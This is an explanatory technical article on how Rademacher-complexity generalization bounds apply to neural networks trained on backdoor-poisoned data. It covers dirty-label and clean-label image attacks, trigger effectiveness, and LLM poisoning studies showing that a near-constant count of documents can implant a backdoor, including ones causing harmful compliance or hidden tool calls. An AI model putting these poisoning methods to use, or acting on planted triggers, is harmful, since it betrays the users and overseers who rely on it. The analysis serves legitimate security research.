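# What Rademacher-complexity generalization bounds can and cannot say about neural networks trained on poisoned data

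## Backdoor poisoning and Rademacher complexity

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs about as well as any other model, but when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. The attacker usually plants the rule by adding a small number of doctored examples to the training data, which is called poisoning.

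A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on its training data. Many such bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. A backdoored model is meant to be correct on ordinary inputs and to produce the attacker's chosen output on triggered ones, but its training yields a single error rate, the one on the poisoned training set. Generalization bounds can be used to work out how much that rate implies about each behavior, although the classical theorems assume unpoisoned data and must be adapted first.

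### A backdoor in an image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images split evenly among ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any image "bird" when it contains a trigger, a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner of the image. "Bird" is the target label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced attacks of this kind, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

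In the original form of the attack, the attacker picks a few training images at random, such as a truck and a frog, stamps the pattern on each one and changes its label to "bird". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this label-changing poisoning "dirty-label". Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective with about 75 such images out of 50,000. Its weakness is that a person can see that a truck labelled "bird" is mislabelled. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, used it to score a training set containing 100 poisoned images, and inspected the roughly 300 images whose labels it scored as least plausible. About 20 of these were poisoned, and several were obviously mislabelled.

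In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the pattern only on images that already show birds and leaves every label unchanged, so no wrong label reveals the attack. Stamping alone hardly works. With a quarter of the target class stamped, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. Turner and colleagues argue that the network can still classify a stamped bird from its ordinary features, so nothing pushes it to use the corner pattern. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation that raises the loss of a separately trained network. With the perturbation method, 75 stamped images were enough for more than 50% success on half of the classes. A later attack, *Narcissus* (2022), poisons only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05%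 of the whole training set, and its attacker needs to know only some representative examples of the target class.

Those last two percentages describe the same images as fractions of different sets. Let k be the number of poisoned examples, α the poisoned fraction of the target class and ρ the poisoned fraction of the whole training set. For 75 stamped birds in CIFAR-10, k = 75, α = 1.5% and ρ = 0.15%. Papers differ over which rate they report, and with ten equal classes the two rates differ by a factor of ten. In the original attack, Gu and colleagues add stamped copies and keep the originals, so copying a fraction p of the training set gives ρ = p/(1 + p).

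Clean error is the probability that the model misclassifies a new input without a trigger. The attack success rate is the probability that the model gives a new triggered input the target label, and the attack failure rate is one minus this. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, for all 90 ordered pairs of a source digit and a target digit. Clean error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and the attack failure rate was at most 0.09%. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean error of about 15% and an attack success rate of 98.3% on CIFAR-10 for a white-square trigger at ρ = 20%. With a different trigger, a watermark, and one-fortieth as much poison (ρ = 0.5%), the figures were nearly the same, at about 14%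 and 98.6%. In all these cases, testing the model on held-out clean images would not reveal the backdoor.

Turner and colleagues compute the attack success rate only over images outside the target class. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averages over all images, including those in the target class, which here is birds. Under the second definition, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger still has a 10% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the images are birds.

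### Fitting random signs

Let 𝒟 be the distribution that produces labelled examples (x, y), and let the training set contain N examples. The population error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new example (x, y) drawn from 𝒟. Its training error is the fraction of the N training examples that it misclassifies. The generalization gap is the population error minus the training error.

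For a single classifier fixed before seeing the data, the generalization gap is easy to bound. The training error is then an average of N independent coin flips, which quickly approaches its expected value as N grows. But training chooses a classifier because it does well on the data, so this argument no longer applies. The usual solution is to bound the gap for every classifier that training could have returned. The set of these classifiers is called the hypothesis class, for instance all networks of a given width and depth, and a guarantee that covers every member at once is called uniform convergence.

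How hard uniform convergence is depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity measures this with a thought experiment. Attach to each training example zᵢ a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over all the ways the signs could have fallen:

Rad(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/N) · (σ₁h(z₁) + σ₂h(z₂) + … + σ_N h(z_N)) ]

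For infinite classes, the maximum becomes a supremum. Averaging over the signs alone, with the sample held fixed, gives the empirical Rademacher complexity, which one can in principle compute from the data. If we also average over the draw of the sample, we get a property of the class, the distribution and N.

Two points, x₁ and x₂, are enough for an example. Each function outputs +1 or −1, so we can describe it by its pair of outputs on these points. The four possible sign patterns are equally likely. The table shows the highest average agreement the class can achieve with each pattern as the class grows.

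| Class | Signs ++ | Signs +− | Signs −+ | Signs −− | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only (+1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Add (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Add (−1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Add (+1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A class containing a single function has zero Rademacher complexity because it cannot adapt to noise. The full class of four functions can match any signs. A good fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that this class will generalize, since it would have fitted any other labels as well.

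Linear functions allow an exact treatment for any N. Let the class contain every function x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector has length at most C, and let every input have length at most χ. For given signs, the sum in the definition is the inner product of w with the vector v = σ₁x₁ + … + σ_N x_N. The best w points along v and has length C, so the maximum equals C‖v‖/N. What remains is the average length of v. An average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length, and the squared length is easy: it expands into the terms ‖xᵢ‖² plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩, and the cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. This leaves ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_N‖², which is at most Nχ². Therefore

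Rad(linear class) ≤ C · √(Nχ²) / N = Cχ/√N.

Two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with C = 1, attain the limit because v has length √2 whatever the signs, and √2/2 = 1/√2. If the two inputs coincide, the complexity drops to 1/2, since every function gives both the same value. The result does not depend on the number of pixels. Changing the images can affect it only through their length χ or, in a finer analysis, through how the inputs lie relative to each other.

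### The standard bound, and what it assumes

With probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the training set, every f in the class satisfies

population error ≤ training error + 2 × complexity + √(ln(1/ξ)/2N).

The failure probability is written ξ here instead of the usual δ because δ denotes the trigger in the backdoor literature. The bound uses the complexity of the error indicators, the functions that equal 1 where f is wrong and 0 where it is right. For classifiers with outputs ±1, this is half the value in the table above. For the full class of four, the complexity term in the bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which makes the bound on its error vacuous.

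The learner observes the training error, which a flexible class can reduce to zero. The complexity term accounts for having chosen f after seeing the data, and it causes nearly all the problems with these bounds. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and it is small, about 0.007 for N = 50,000 and ξ = 0.01.

The proof first shows that the largest gap between population error and sample error, over all functions in the class, stays close to its average. Replacing one training example changes this largest gap by at most 1/N, so a standard concentration inequality keeps it within √(ln(1/ξ)/2N) of its average, with the stated probability. The second step bounds that average by using a second sample of N fresh examples in place of the population. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference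 in error but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because both examples come from 𝒟. Multiplying each pair's contribution by a random sign therefore doesn't change the average. Splitting the difference back into its two samples gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) states the version that uses the empirical complexity. For losses between 0 and 1, its last term is 3√(ln(2/ξ)/2N), which is slightly worse because the complexity must also be estimated from the sample. The paper adds that the complexity of the loss class matches the largest generalization gap in the class up to constants, so the bound is about as tight as a uniform convergence bound can be. But the network that training returns may generalize far better than the worst member of its class, which is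 why bounds of this type often exceed measured gaps.

Both steps of the proof assume that the training examples are independent. The swap also requires every example to come from 𝒟, the distribution on which the user will evaluate the model. Poisoning can violate these assumptions in more than one way.

An image stamped with a trigger is not a draw from 𝒟, because no camera produced it. A fraction ρ of the training set therefore comes from the wrong distribution if the user cares about clean error, and nearly all of it does if the user cares about error on triggered images.

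The examples may also stop being independent. In the clean-label procedure that Yu and colleagues analyse, the attacker randomly selects a fraction α of the examples with the target label and replaces each x by x + P(x), where the trigger P(x) may differ from image to image. Fixing the fraction makes the examples slightly dependent, because if one target-label example is left clean, another must be poisoned. The dependence is much stronger if the attacker computes P by training a network on the clean training set, as one of their theorems assumes, because every poisoned image then depends on every other image in the set. Replacing one clean example may also change all k poisoned images, so the largest gap can move by (k + 1)/N, whereas the proof allowed only 1/N.

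Yu and colleagues state that poisoned datasets fail the independence condition. This is true of their procedure but not of poisoning in general. If an attacker fixes one trigger beforehand and poisons each example independently with a fixed probability, the training examples are still independent. However, they come from a different distribution than the clean data, and any resulting bound applies only to that distribution.

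### Margins and the spectral-norm bound

The linear calculation applied to real-valued scores, but the standard bound uses the complexity of error indicators. An indicator jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses a boundary, so low complexity for the scores doesn't guarantee low complexity for the indicators. A loss that also penalizes correct predictions with scores near the boundary avoids this problem.

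A network for m classes outputs m scores and predicts the class with the highest. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is positive when the prediction is right. Choose a threshold γ > 0. The margin loss, or ramp loss, is 1 when the margin is zero or less, 0 when it is γ or more, and falls along a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the error indicator, so a bound on the average margin loss is also a bound on the error. And it changes no faster than 1/γ times the margin. Applying a function with that property to a class multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. For a two-class linear model that predicts by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, with y⟨w, x⟩ as the margin, the standard bound becomes

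population error ≤ training margin loss + 2Cχ/(γ√N) + √(ln(1/ξ)/2N).

A large γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as nearly wrong.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this to deep networks, and Zeng and colleagues later adapted their bound to networks that face a trigger. The network has L layers. Layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Aᵢ and then applies a fixed nonlinearity φᵢ, so that a network with three layers computes φ₃(A₃φ₂(A₂φ₁(A₁x))). Each φᵢ must send zero to zero. With probability at least 1 − ξ over N independent draws, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

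population error ≤ training margin loss + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln(W) / (γN) + √(ln(1/ξ)/N) ),

where R, the spectral complexity of the network, is

R = (∏ᵢ κᵢsᵢ) × ( ∑ᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The symbols mean the following.

- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training inputs. If each input has length at most χ, then ‖X‖ is at most χ√N.
- W is the largest dimension of any layer, with the input counted as a layer.
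- κᵢ is the largest factor by which the nonlinearity φᵢ can increase the distance between two vectors. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, κᵢ = 1.
- sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- bᵢ measures how far Aᵢ lies from a reference matrix Mᵢ that one chooses before seeing the data, often zero. Take the difference Aᵢ − Mᵢ, compute the length of each row (one row per unit of the layer) and add the lengths up.
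- Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The product ∏ᵢ κᵢsᵢ limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. The second factor corrects for the size of the weight matrices beyond their largest stretch. For one layer with κ₁ = 1 and M₁ = 0, the formula reduces to R = b₁, and the complexity term becomes χb₁ln(W)/(γ√N). This matches the linear result, with b₁ in place of C and an extra factor of ln(W).

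The margin has to appear as a ratio to R. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on bounds of this type, explains why a bound that used the margin alone would be invalid. Multiplying the last weight matrix of a ReLU network with a linear output by ten increases every margin tenfold without changing any prediction, so the margin alone would make the network look ten times safer. In the 2017 bound, with zero reference matrices, R also grows tenfold, so the ratio does not change.

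The proof uses covering numbers. A covering number counts how many representative functions are needed so that every function in the class lies within a given distance of one of them on the training data. Bartlett and colleagues cover the possible outputs of the first layer, apply the nonlinearity to this cover, use the result to cover the second layer's outputs, and continue through the remaining layers. Errors from early layers grow by the stretch factors of the later layers, which produces the product of spectral norms. Dudley's integral, a standard tool, then converts covering numbers into a Rademacher complexity bound. Their lower bound shows that the complexity of the class does depend on the product of spectral norms, but they have no matching lower bound for the correction factor.

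The theorem is useless for estimating actual error rates at ordinary sample sizes. In the version with explicit constants, which fixes the limits on the norms beforehand, the complexity term is 72 ln(2W) ln(N)/√N times χR/γ. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so W is at least that, and for N = 50,000 the multiplier is at least 30. But with zero reference matrices, no margin can exceed √2·χR. A γ small enough to leave any training example with zero margin loss therefore puts the complexity term above 20. Raising γ further lowers the complexity term but increases the margin loss, and the total always stays above 1. Bartlett and colleagues therefore used the formula for comparisons. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones. The raw margins looked alike, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins under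 random labels were clearly smaller. This is the right order, since a network cannot generalize from random labels.

Another bound on Rademacher complexity depends only on the size of the network, not on its weights. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points on which those functions can produce every possible labelling, and a class of VC dimension d has Rademacher complexity at most a constant times √(d/N). For ReLU networks of width W and depth D, the VC dimension is at most of order W²D² up to logarithmic factors, so the complexity is at most of order WD/√N, again up to logarithmic factors. The clean-error bound of Yu and colleagues contains a term of this form, with an extra factor of √m for m classes. For a network only 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, WD/√N is already about 4.5 at N = 50,000.

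### Three populations

"Population error" depends on which distribution is taken as the population, and with a backdoor there are three to consider. The first is the distribution 𝒟 of clean inputs with their true labels, where the error is the clean error. The second is the distribution of triggered inputs, each paired with the target label. The error there is the attack failure rate, so a low value means the attack usually succeeds. The third is the poisoned mixture from which the training set is drawn. Under label-changing poisoning, a draw from the mixture is a clean example with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise a stamped image labelled "bird". Under clean-label poisoning, it is an ordinary example, except that a fraction α of the birds carry the stamp.

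Training error is always measured on the mixture, because the learner has only the poisoned set. It can be low while either of the other two errors is high, and the experiments of Turner and colleagues include both cases. In their naive clean-label attack, the network could fit the stamped images of the target class from their ordinary features, and it still mostly gave triggered images of other classes their own labels. In another experiment, they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class after making them hard to recognise. The network then relied on the trigger alone to identify that class, and it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

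## Randomly placed triggers with changed labels: what the standard bound already proves

Label-changing poisoning makes it hard for a network to fit the training set while ignoring the trigger, because a truck image stamped with the trigger and labelled "bird" counts as a training error unless the network classifies it as "bird". If the attacker also picks the images to poison at random, the standard bound applies to the poisoned training set unchanged. It then bounds the network's error on clean images and also guarantees that the backdoor works.

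### One theorem, two guarantees

Suppose the attacker fixes a trigger δ and a target label t before seeing the data. The attacker then tosses a biased coin for each of the N training examples and, with probability ρ, replaces (x, y) with (x + δ, t), whatever y was. This makes the training set an independent sample from the mixture (1 − ρ)𝒟 + ρ𝒯, where 𝒯 is the distribution of triggered inputs paired with the target label. For any classifier,

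error on the mixture = (1 − ρ) × clean error + ρ × attack failure rate.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the clean error is at most the mixture error divided by 1 − ρ, and the attack failure rate is at most the mixture error divided by ρ. The standard bound limits the mixture error, so it also limits both of these rates. Dividing by a small ρ makes the bound on the attack failure rate loose, but there is a way to avoid that division.

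The following two inequalities are a derivation from the standard bound, not a result quoted from the literature. Once the coins have fallen, the training set consists of two groups: N − k untouched examples, which are independent draws from 𝒟, and k poisoned examples, which are independent draws from 𝒯. We can apply the standard bound to each group separately. Each of these statements then holds with probability at least 1 − ξ for every classifier in the class:

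clean error ≤ training error/(1 − ρ) + 2 × complexity on N − k clean examples + √(ln(1/ξ)/2(N − k)),

attack failure rate ≤ training error on the k poisoned examples + 2 × complexity on k triggered examples + √(ln(1/ξ)/2k).

Here ρ is the actual fraction k/N. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) appears because all of the network's training mistakes might be among the N − k clean examples. The inequalities hold even though the learner cannot see which examples are clean, because they cover every network that training could return.

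The theorem that certifies clean accuracy also certifies the attack if k is large enough. If a user argues that a network's clean error must be low because the network fits its training data and its hypothesis class is simple, the same argument shows that the backdoor works. A sharper estimate of the complexity would strengthen both conclusions.

The attack can still fail if the network does not fit the poisoned examples. A network that ignores the trigger and classifies every image correctly is counted wrong on every stamped image that doesn't show a bird, because the labels were changed. With ten equal classes and ρ = 1%, its training error is about 0.9%. A network with a training error of 0.5% makes 250 mistakes on 50,000 examples. The training-error term in the clean-error bound is then at most 0.505%, so not knowing where the mistakes are matters little to the user. But the bound on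 the attack failure rate starts at 50% if all 250 are among the 500 poisoned examples, and at zero if none are. Overall training error is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack works unless it is well below ρ.

Small changes to the poisoning procedure barely affect the bound. It still applies if the attacker poisons exactly k randomly chosen examples instead of tossing a coin for each one. In the attack of Gu and colleagues, each stamped copy depends on an original that stays in the training set, but the argument requires only that the examples within each group be independent, and they still are. If the attacker stamps only images from outside the target class, birds, that class is slightly overrepresented among the clean examples. For ten equal classes and ρ = 1%, this raises the factor on the training error from 1.010 to 1.011.

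### The cost of dividing by ρ

With N = 50,000, ρ = 1%, k = 500 and 95% confidence (ξ = 0.05), the last term in the bound on the attack failure rate is √(ln 20/1000), or about 0.055. If we set the complexity to zero for now, a network that fits all 500 poisoned examples would have an attack success rate of at least 94.5%. The last term in the mixture bound is only 0.0055, because it uses all 50,000 examples, but dividing by ρ raises it to 0.55. Treating the poisoned examples as their own sample therefore reduces the term by a factor of 1/√ρ, which is ten here. For clean error, both methods give about 0.0055. For the clean-error and attack guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs ξ = 0.025, which raises the attack term to 0.061.

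Zero complexity means that the network is fixed in advance, so 0.055 is the figure one would get from testing a finished network on 500 fresh triggered images. No bound for a trained network can be expected to do better, and real complexity terms are far larger than zero. The size-based term, WD/√N for width W and depth D, was about 4.5 for a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep. For the attack, k = 500 replaces N, and the term rises to about 45. Both values exceed 1, which makes the bounds vacuous. The derivation shows which quantities matter for the attack, but with known complexity bounds it cannot guarantee that an ordinary network has low clean error or a working backdoor.

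### When the attacker chooses after seeing the data

The clean-error bound holds almost regardless of what the poisoned images contain. The attacker could compute the trigger from the whole training set, or insert random noise with random labels, and the N − k untouched examples would still be a random sample from 𝒟. The attack guarantee is more fragile because it requires a trigger that does not depend on the images the attacker stamps. The attacker can meet this requirement by designing the trigger on other images.

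Both guarantees assume that the attacker replaces randomly chosen examples. Suppose instead that the attacker inspects all N examples before choosing which to replace. If just under 1% of the population consists of trucks seen from behind, an attacker who can replace 1% of the examples can replace nearly every such truck in the training set. A network might then misclassify all trucks seen from behind, classify every other clean example correctly, and have a clean error of almost 1% however large N is. The subset argument fails because the untouched examples no longer represent 𝒟.

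A weaker guarantee survives. The original N examples were independent draws from 𝒟, so the standard bound holds on them, and the attacker replaced only k. Any network's mistakes on the original set therefore exceed its mistakes on the poisoned set by at most k, which gives

clean error ≤ training error + ρ + 2 × complexity on N clean examples + √(ln(1/ξ)/2N).

This holds even though the attacker uses the sample to influence which network training returns, because the bound covers every network in the class. But the additive ρ does not shrink with more data. With zero training error and zero complexity, the example above gives 0.0155 instead of 0.0055. As N grows, the first figure approaches 0.01 and the second approaches zero.

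Learning theorists studied this situation long before backdoor attacks. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analyse a model introduced by Leslie Valiant in which each request for a training example has a fixed probability β of returning an arbitrary one. An adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the true rule, the distributions and the learner's internal state, chooses the content of these corrupted examples but not which requests return them. Kearns and Li prove that under very weak conditions on the class of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless β < ε/(1 + ε). They note that 90 percent accuracy therefore requires less than about 10 percent corruption.

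Their proof constructs two scenarios that the learner cannot tell apart. Two candidate rules disagree on two inputs, u and w. In the first scenario, u is a positive example that makes up a fraction ε of the uncorrupted positives, and the adversary always inserts w as a false positive. In the second, u and w swap roles. When (1 − β)ε = β, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε), u and w appear equally often among the examples presented as positive in both scenarios. A similar construction handles the negatives. The learner therefore has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, its error is ε.

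This threshold matches the subset bound. Suppose some rule in the class labels every clean input correctly. That rule errs on at most the k corrupted examples, so a learner that minimizes training error reaches a training error of ρ or less. Its clean error is then at most ρ/(1 − ρ) plus terms that vanish with N, which is Kearns and Li's limit solved for the error rather than the corruption rate. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) therefore can't be improved in general. For an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt, the same reasoning applied to the additive bound gives 2ρ. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work for the same figure as the best a deterministic decision rule can achieve under "nasty" noise, where the adversary sees the whole sample and picks which examples to corrupt. At a corruption rate of 1%, the two limits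 are 1.01% and 2%.

The factor of two applies to learners with unlimited time, which can search through every rule in the class. Blanc and colleagues study algorithms that must run in reasonable time. They find that if the learner must cope with every possible input distribution, any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily wide under a standard cryptographic assumption. For any ratio r, there is then a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at some malicious rate, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy at a nasty rate r times smaller. Blanc and colleagues build these classes from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, so we can't infer from the result how much selection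 helps an attacker against an image classifier.

A backdoor attacker has little reason to choose which examples to poison after seeing them. Doing so raises the worst-case clean error, which the attacker wants to keep low to avoid suspicion. Choosing at random is easier and keeps the guarantee that the attack succeeds. Some other selection might work better in practice, but this proof wouldn't cover it.

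### What makes a trigger effective

In the two inequalities above, the trigger hardly appears. It can change the complexity on triggered examples a little, and otherwise it acts through the training error: if triggered images look like clean images of other classes, no network can fit both sets of labels. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, make this overlap explicit. They study the coin-tossing procedure with two classes and one fixed trigger, and they measure risk, the average discrepancy between the probability a model predicts and the correct one. Let R be the trained model's risk on the poisoned mixture. Their upper bounds are

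clean risk ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C · (T/(1 − ρ))^a,

risk on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C · (T/ρ)^a.

The constants C and a, with a between 0 and 1, describe how smoothly the loss varies. The tail probability T is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes this probability larger. The result assumes that the density of each class falls with distance from its mean. It also requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the component of the gap between the class means along the trigger's direction.

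The factors 1/(1 − ρ) and 1/ρ are the same as those in the mixture calculation. The terms in T appear because R compares the model with the best possible predictor for the mixture. Where clean and triggered inputs overlap, that predictor compromises between the two sets of labels, so even a model that learns the mixture perfectly makes errors on both populations. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that if clean inputs of the non-target class are common where triggered inputs land, both risks stay above a positive level however well the model learns the mixture.

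The trigger's length and direction therefore both matter. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. A trigger succeeds if both risks shrink as fast as the clean risk of a model trained on clean data. With Gaussian classes and a fixed ρ, a trigger in the best direction succeeds if its squared length is at least some constant times ln N, and fails below a smaller constant times ln N. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why triggers too faint for people to see can work. It may also explain why a single bright pixel was enough for Gu and colleagues, since the corners of handwritten-digit images are almost always black.

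Their experiments agree qualitatively with the theory. In a simulation with two Gaussian classes, 100 training points and ρ = 20%, errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance, which was perpendicular to the line between the class means. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. On CIFAR-10, when they raised the pixel value of a BadNets patch from 15 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack success rate rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%.

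A margin calculation for linear models, again a derivation and not a quoted result, shows that a fainter trigger needs more poisoned examples before the bound can certify it. Suppose a two-class linear model, with weight vector w of length at most C, classifies a truck correctly with margin γ and the stamped truck as a bird, also with margin γ. The trigger must then move the score by at least 2γ. It can move the score by at most C‖δ‖, so C/γ is at least 2/‖δ‖. The complexity term 2Cχ/(γ√k), where χ is the largest length of an input, is therefore at least 4χ/(‖δ‖√k). For a trigger one-tenth as long as the image, this falls below 1 only when k, the number of poisoned examples, exceeds 1,600.

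This is consistent with the theorem that an arbitrarily faint trigger can succeed, because that theorem concerns the limit of large N at a fixed ρ, where k also grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that R falls as fast as the risk of a clean model on clean data. Complexity bounds are meant to establish facts of that kind, but Wang and colleagues take this one as a premise, arguing that clean and poisoned distributions usually belong to the same broad family. They leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

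### Count or rate

A shrinking ρ is the realistic case for language models, whose training sets are so large that an attacker could hardly control a fixed percentage. In this case, the two methods of bounding the attack failure rate give different results. Dividing a mixture bound of order 1/√N by ρ = k/N gives √N/k, which grows as clean data is added and k stays fixed. Treating the poisoned examples as their own sample gives a term of order 1/√k, which doesn't depend on N. This second bound is tighter, and it suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share.

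Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this directly. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

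Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They compared the models' continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same.

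The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples seen so far. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

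The bound applies to these language models only by analogy. It concerns a classifier with a fixed list of labels and an error rate, while a language model generates text, and the experiments measured perplexity or the behaviour of whole responses. Even as an analogy, the bound can't predict whether a learner will fit the k poisoned examples when they are a tiny part of the data, because it takes the training error on those examples as given. Experiments showed that models still learned 250 documents among 260 billion tokens.

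The complexity term in the size-based bound also grows with model size, but the number of poisoned documents needed did not. For this bound to stay informative, k must grow at least in proportion to W²D², which is roughly the number of parameters times the depth. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, that product grows at least 22-fold. If 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the formula would require more than 5,000 for the largest, but 250 were enough. A bound based on weight norms grows only as much as the norms grow relative to the margins, but no term in it keeps the required count constant. Neither bound has a threshold between 100 and 250 documents. With 95% confidence and zero complexity, the last term falls smoothly from 0.12 to 0.08 over that range.

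The order of training also affects backdoors in practice, but the bound does not depend on it. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and in another of their experiments the backdoors from pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning.

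The near-constant count may hold only for easy behaviours. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy such as stealing data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) supports this caution. It tested an agentic backdoor, one that affects the actions a model takes, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, about 600 times the 0.00016% that was enough to make the largest model of Souly and colleagues produce gibberish. Even with 32 attempts at each prompt, the attack success rate was only 20% to 24% after each of the later stages of training. These figures come from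 a single training run, so the exact values may be unreliable.

Results from fine-tuning conflict. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor made the model issue hidden tool calls (instructions to outside software). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The count therefore mattered, although the threshold was higher than for gibberish. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which measured how often a poisoned model mentioned a chosen subject, found that the rate mattered instead, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The two papers tested different kinds of attack, and neither establishes what determines whether count or rate matters in general.

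The share of poisoned examples does seem to affect behaviour without the trigger, which fits the factor 1/(1 − ρ) in the clean-error bound. In *SilentCall*, when poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts in 31 of the 36 models where it had been installed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured only the damage to clean performance and found that it roughly follows a power law in the poisoning rate.

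## A bound on clean error after clean-label poisoning

If an attacker poisons examples chosen at random from the whole training set, the untouched examples are still a random sample from the clean distribution 𝒟. Under clean-label poisoning they are not, because every poisoned example comes from the target class. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 500 of the 5,000 bird images in the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 1% of all the training images. Birds then make up 4,500 of the 49,500 untouched images, or 9.1% instead of 10%. This shortage grows as the attacker poisons more images, and no bound that treats the untouched images as one sample from 𝒟 accounts for it.

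Yu and colleagues solve this problem by treating the target class separately. Their Theorem 4.1 covers ReLU networks of width W and depth D that sort inputs into m classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a randomly chosen fraction α of the target class. With probability at least 1 − ξ − O(1/N), every such network satisfies

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error + O( √(mW²D²/(N(1 − α)²)) + √(ln(2/ξ)/(N(1 − α))) ).

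Because of the factor in front of the training error, the theorem does not bound the generalization gap. It guarantees low clean error only when the network fits the poisoned set almost perfectly and N is large enough.

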